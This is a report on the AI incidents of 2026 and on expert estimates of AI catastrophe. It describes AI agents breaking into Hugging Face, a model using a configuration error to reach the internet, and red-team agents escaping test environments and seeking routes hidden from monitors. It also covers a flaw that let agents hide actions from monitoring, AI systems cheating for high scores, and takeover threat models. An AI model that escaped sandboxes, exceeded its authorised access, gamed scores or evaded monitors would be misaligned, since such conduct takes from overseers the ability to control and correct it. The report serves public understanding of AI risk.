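On 18 August, a month after detecting the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI was also moving resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer after its own models' break-ins.

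In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

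OpenAI spent part of the pause getting teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network security, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

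This response was quick by most standards and came before anyone had died. But the September escape came after the August pause, so any repairs OpenAI had made by then weren't enough to prevent it. The later repairs are also hard for outsiders to judge. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

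The same exercise showed that a fix can exist for months without reaching users. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, but they didn't know it was a security problem and didn't release a new version, so attackers could have used the flaw for most of the year.

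Big Technology dismisses the pauses as short delays and argues that the industry is waiting for a catastrophe before it acts. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which stopped training even though it had already contained the incident. But the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for long enough to lose its position. An eleven-day pause is less than a quarter of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. A company might readily accept a pause that short but refuse to stop for six months unless its rivals did too.

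### Laws, an accord and a declaration

Governments have responded more slowly, and none of the new international or federal commitments has legal force.

Legislators in California and New York wrote their states' frontier AI laws before the July attack, so these laws aren't evidence that the attack led to new ones. Their rules on reporting incidents may still help regulators learn about dangerous failures before one kills many people.

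On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would face bad publicity but no penalty.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed another agreement in Paris, four months after the Hugging Face attack. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The main commitments are these:

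- Governments, researchers and developers will work out common methods for evaluating frontier models and publish any findings that aren't sensitive.
- Developers will disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use.
- Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger.
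- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns.

The commitment on internal use is well chosen, since several of the 2026 incidents happened before release. The commitment on sharing information could shorten the response lag by letting companies learn from each other's failures. But the signatories only recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, and they don't set a deadline for reporting.

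Developers promise to shut down only models "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. They acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but also want to keep the benefits of open release. Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of models without safeguards, is a signatory.

The countries and companies that didn't sign the declaration may matter more than those that did. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though others can still join. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to sign both the White House accord and the Paris declaration.

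Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doesn't object to what the AI safety declaration Canada joined says, but in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* he says it won't work without regulators to follow it up. He suggests that anyone who thinks voluntary standards are effective talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over violent content but hadn't told the police. It is hard to know whether telling them would have prevented the attack, but the case shows that a company can notice a warning sign and respond to it without alerting anyone outside the company.

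### Preparing for accidents that nobody prevents

Small failures may not always lead to repairs in time, so people can also try to make later failures less deadly. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to keep happening even if companies work hard to prevent them. Jackson argues that prevention is necessary but that societies also need resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover quickly.

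His argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in systems with many interacting parts, because two small failures can combine in a way no designer foresaw. One might start a fire just as another silences the alarm. A university can usually recover from such failures because it has time to spare and other ways of getting things done. In a power grid, failures spread because events happen quickly and each part depends on others. The 2003 blackout, in which an alarm program failed, fits this description closely.

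Perrow's theory also gives a reason to doubt that learning from failure makes systems safer. After a fire, for example, engineers install another alarm, which guards against the same accident but adds a new part that can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways. Jackson expects AI agents to make this problem worse, because they act fast, behave unpredictably and connect systems that used to be separate.

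Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and recommends firebreaks to stop them spreading. A company could limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake leads to ten unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. It could also give agents narrower permissions, which would probably have saved PocketOS's database. According to a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

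Hospitals, power companies and emergency services would also need a way to work without AI. This costs money, since somebody has to maintain the old equipment and staff have to practise using it.

Jackson points out that emergency workers may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but not to a data centre where an AI agent seems to be disrupting the local grid. The same data centre may run systems for hundreds of other customers, and working out which one to switch off could take too long. He wants operators to build ways of isolating a single customer's AI, and governments to decide in advance who can order a shutdown.

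Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, but they include wider access to open models, so that more people can defend themselves. They recognise that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Wider access would also rule out recalls, which are one of the main ways to correct a mistake.

Jackson deliberately leaves human extinction and other global catastrophes out of his scenarios, and he doesn't estimate how many lives resilience would save. In the fastest case in the illustration of a growing harm, halving the risk to each person would reduce deaths from 3,000 to 1,500, while cutting the response lag to six months would reduce them to 90. Resilience matters most when a quick fix isn't possible, such as in a pandemic before there is a vaccine.

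His main reason for optimism is that resilience could be a competitive advantage. He imagines a company or country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but suffers 5 per cent less damage from accidents, and eventually overtakes it. As an invented example, suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and damage of 95, for a net gain of 5. The latecomer, with the same benefits and 5 per cent less damage, gains 9.75 a year. If it starts three years late, its total gains match the leader's a little over three years after it starts.

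But if the damage is only 5 a year, the leader gains 95 and the rival 95.25, so the rival needs more than 1,100 years to catch up. The financial reward for resilience is therefore large only when AI already does nearly as much harm as good.

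## How likely do experts think such a catastrophe is?

Nobody has published a well-supported probability that AI products will cause thousands or millions of deaths. Expert estimates for related events range from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. Much of this spread comes from experts answering different questions. Several of the estimates are for catastrophes that could happen without anybody dying.

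### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey covered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, unemployment and false information. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They first answered in September 2025. In October and November, they saw the other experts' answers, with anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one.

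If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. They also gave estimates for a world that adopted cost-effective safeguards. The five risks they rated most severe were as follows:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
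| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

### A catastrophe without deaths

These percentages cover several kinds of catastrophe, not just mass death. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. One of the experts pointed out that the financial threshold is low. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total, even if everyone else was better off.

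Cybercrime could reach the financial threshold even more easily. If it costs the world about $500 billion a year, as Anterola and colleagues report, AI would need to account for only 4 per cent of that cost over five years. Another expert wrote that attacks involving AI had already passed the threshold.

The definition is also too strict as a measure of deaths. A disaster that killed 900,000 people would only count as "severe", which is the level below "catastrophic" and starts at 100 deaths. The description of the "severe" level includes the phrase "large-scale loss of life". The 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks therefore includes expensive disasters that kill nobody and leaves out most of the death tolls that matter here. The probabilities for "severe" harm wouldn't help much either, because a loss of $100 million is enough to qualify.

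IDM, an Australian trade publication, gave all three parts of the definition in its report on the study. Someone who remembers only "catastrophe" and "10 per cent" could easily misunderstand the finding.

### Forecasts that count deaths

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about deaths in a 2022 tournament. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Some participants were AI experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events a few months or years ahead.

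The median AI expert gave such a catastrophe a 12 per cent chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 2.1 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent for experts and 0.4 per cent for superforecasters. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the two groups' forecasts ended up almost as far apart as they began.

For the period to 2030, estimates of the 800-million-death catastrophe ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. That looks tiny beside 21 per cent, but the two groups may disagree less than it seems. If the sizes of AI disasters followed the pattern for wars described earlier, the share of million-death disasters that went on to kill 800 million would be

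(1/800)^0.5 ≈ 3.5 per cent

Someone who gave 800 million deaths a 0.35 per cent chance would then give a million deaths about a 10 per cent chance. A superforecaster who said 0.01 per cent would give a million deaths about 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow this pattern, so the calculation shows only that a large difference in death tolls can explain a large difference in probabilities.

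Both groups underestimated AI progress, so the superforecasters' past records are not enough reason to trust their forecasts about it. The median expert in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts, it found no clear link between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about long-term risks.

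In 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which is closer to the question of large-scale loss of life. It asked experts in biology and biosecurity about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kill more than 100,000. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The difference implies at least

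(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200

extra expected deaths a year. Most of the experts thought that AI wouldn't be this good until after 2030, but a test that the institute ran with SecureBio suggested that one model had already managed it by April 2025. However, the test consisted of written questions, and novices with AI did little better than those without it in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

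The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The death threshold is useful, but the question could resolve "yes" because of financial losses alone.

### A verdict from 2024

Not every analysis ends in a number. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, considered whether models like ChatGPT could take over the world and cause a catastrophe, such as killing everyone. He listed six abilities that might make this possible: improving themselves, planning against opponents, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. The AI would also need dangerous goals. He wrote the risk as

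R = P_T × P_K

where P_T depends on the six abilities and P_K on the goals.

Baum concluded that the models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might need. He didn't calculate R, because he thought the theory too uncertain. He advised governments to watch for warning signs and said that more aggressive measures might not be justified until some appeared.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it is now out of date. AI agents have since broken into real organisations, including Hugging Face. These break-ins are the sort of warning sign that Baum wanted governments to watch for, though they fall far short of showing that AI has all six abilities.

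### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who argued with Critch about the Production Web, is now much more alarmed about the near future. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, but spoke for himself when he gave three public lectures in Toronto that November. Wiblin (2026) published a transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

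He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with even the US president as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humanity couldn't keep its environment habitable. He doesn't give a death toll, and he would consider a takeover terrible even if everyone survived.

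Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* turned this into a warning that many people would most likely die in the near future, but he hadn't attached a date to it. The remark does imply a rough number. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If p is the chance that an AI accident kills a member of the audience, and cancer causes a quarter of the other deaths, then AI is the likelier cause only if

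p > 0.25 × (1 − p)

which means that p is more than 20 per cent. This covers the rest of a person's life, not three years, and the figure would be lower if each type of cancer counted separately.

His numerical estimates have changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) takes these figures from Gizmodo and notes that he called them personal judgements. That month he also wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By mid-November he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).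 "Catastrophic loss of control" and "takeover" may not mean quite the same thing, so his estimate may have risen by less than it appears.

Explaining his growing alarm, he said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and that AI research might speed up in the same way. He also cited a test that uses freelance jobs of about 10 hours each. AI systems did fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40 per cent by November, Infobae reports. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

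This is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but a takeover also requires AI systems to attempt one. In a podcast interview, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Such a system might never attempt a takeover, but Christiano argues that it might, citing AI systems that cheat to get high scores and the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks developed much as an attempted takeover would. He says the agents in that attack didn't yet see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

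Outsiders can't check some of the evidence. Christiano said three METR researchers had spent weeks looking at Anthropic's private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish the results.

### People who expect extinction, and people who don't

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton didn't think 10 per cent was unreasonable, Antena 3 reports. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes further and forecasts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. Because that forecast depends on someone building such AI, it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

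Bensinger and colleagues also quote two statements by Hinton, either of which a newspaper could report as his view. In one, he says he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In the other, he puts the "existential threat" at more than 50 per cent, without giving a date.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, thinks the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, he told the Associated Press that they are science fiction and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. His security work and his seat on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council give his view some weight. It also gets some support from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI and admits in the same article that he finds it very hard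 to convey specific scenarios.

The point about motives is weaker because, as Baum notes, companies have usually played down their products' dangers to avoid regulation. Guerrero-Saade also gives no probability, so we can't tell whether he would put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or one in a million.

According to Antena 3, the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible way for humanity to die out soon, but he thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse. His view therefore doesn't rule out large-scale loss of life.

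### The estimates side by side

| Who | Event | Period | Minimum deaths | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks | 2025 to 2030 | None | 21% |
| Tournament of 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 800 million | 0.01 to 0.35% |
| Biology experts, 2025 | Epidemic that people cause, if AI matches top virologists | Each year | 100,000 | 1.5% |
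| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Everyone | Over 10% |

Only the biology experts estimated the chance of a death toll between the thousands and the millions, and they considered just one pathway. Hubinger's figure is hard to reconcile with the tournament's, even allowing for four years of progress in AI.

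### Why the numbers are weak

People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers invited 826 experts by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered. The published percentages are averages, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 5 per cent and one says 80, the average is 12.5 per cent, more than twice what nearly all of them said. In the actual survey, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

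There are no past AI catastrophes against which to check anyone's judgement. If a weather forecaster says "10 per cent" on 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. With AI, the forecaster gets one try. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 1 per cent, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If nothing happens, our confidence in the more optimistic expert should rise only to

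0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52 per cent

Even five years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to settle the argument. Christiano accepts that his numbers are not based on a model or a set of similar events, and says that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

The risks also overlap. If a company rushed out a model under weak regulation and a terrorist used it to make a virus, the deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competition and poor governance. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 per cent because such failure leads to other harms. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give about an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10 per cent. The researchers didn't ask the experts for a combined figure and warn against inferring a high one.

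### Does anyone estimate the effect of release speed?

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of companies releasing products more slowly. The 16.6 per cent for competition comes closest, because the description of that risk includes rapid deployment, but it also includes rapid development and rivalry between states. The experts' estimate falls to 7 per cent with safeguards, which suggests that they think safeguards would help, but different experts may have had different ones in mind.

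Christiano connects the risk with the speed of AI development rather than the speed of release. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people develop AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hopes it is much lower otherwise. He told Patel that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Delaying the public release of such a system wouldn't remove that danger. He also wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

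The biology experts thought the yearly risk would fall from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent if companies that sell DNA had to screen orders and developers had to keep capable models on their own servers with strong protections. This estimate covers the effect of limiting who can get a model, but not the effect of release timing.

To measure the effect of release speed, forecasters would have to estimate the same risk under faster and slower releases. For example, they could estimate the chance that AI causes at least 10,000 deaths by 2030 if companies keep releasing models as they do now, and if every model first goes to a small group for three months. There seems to be no published forecast of this kind.
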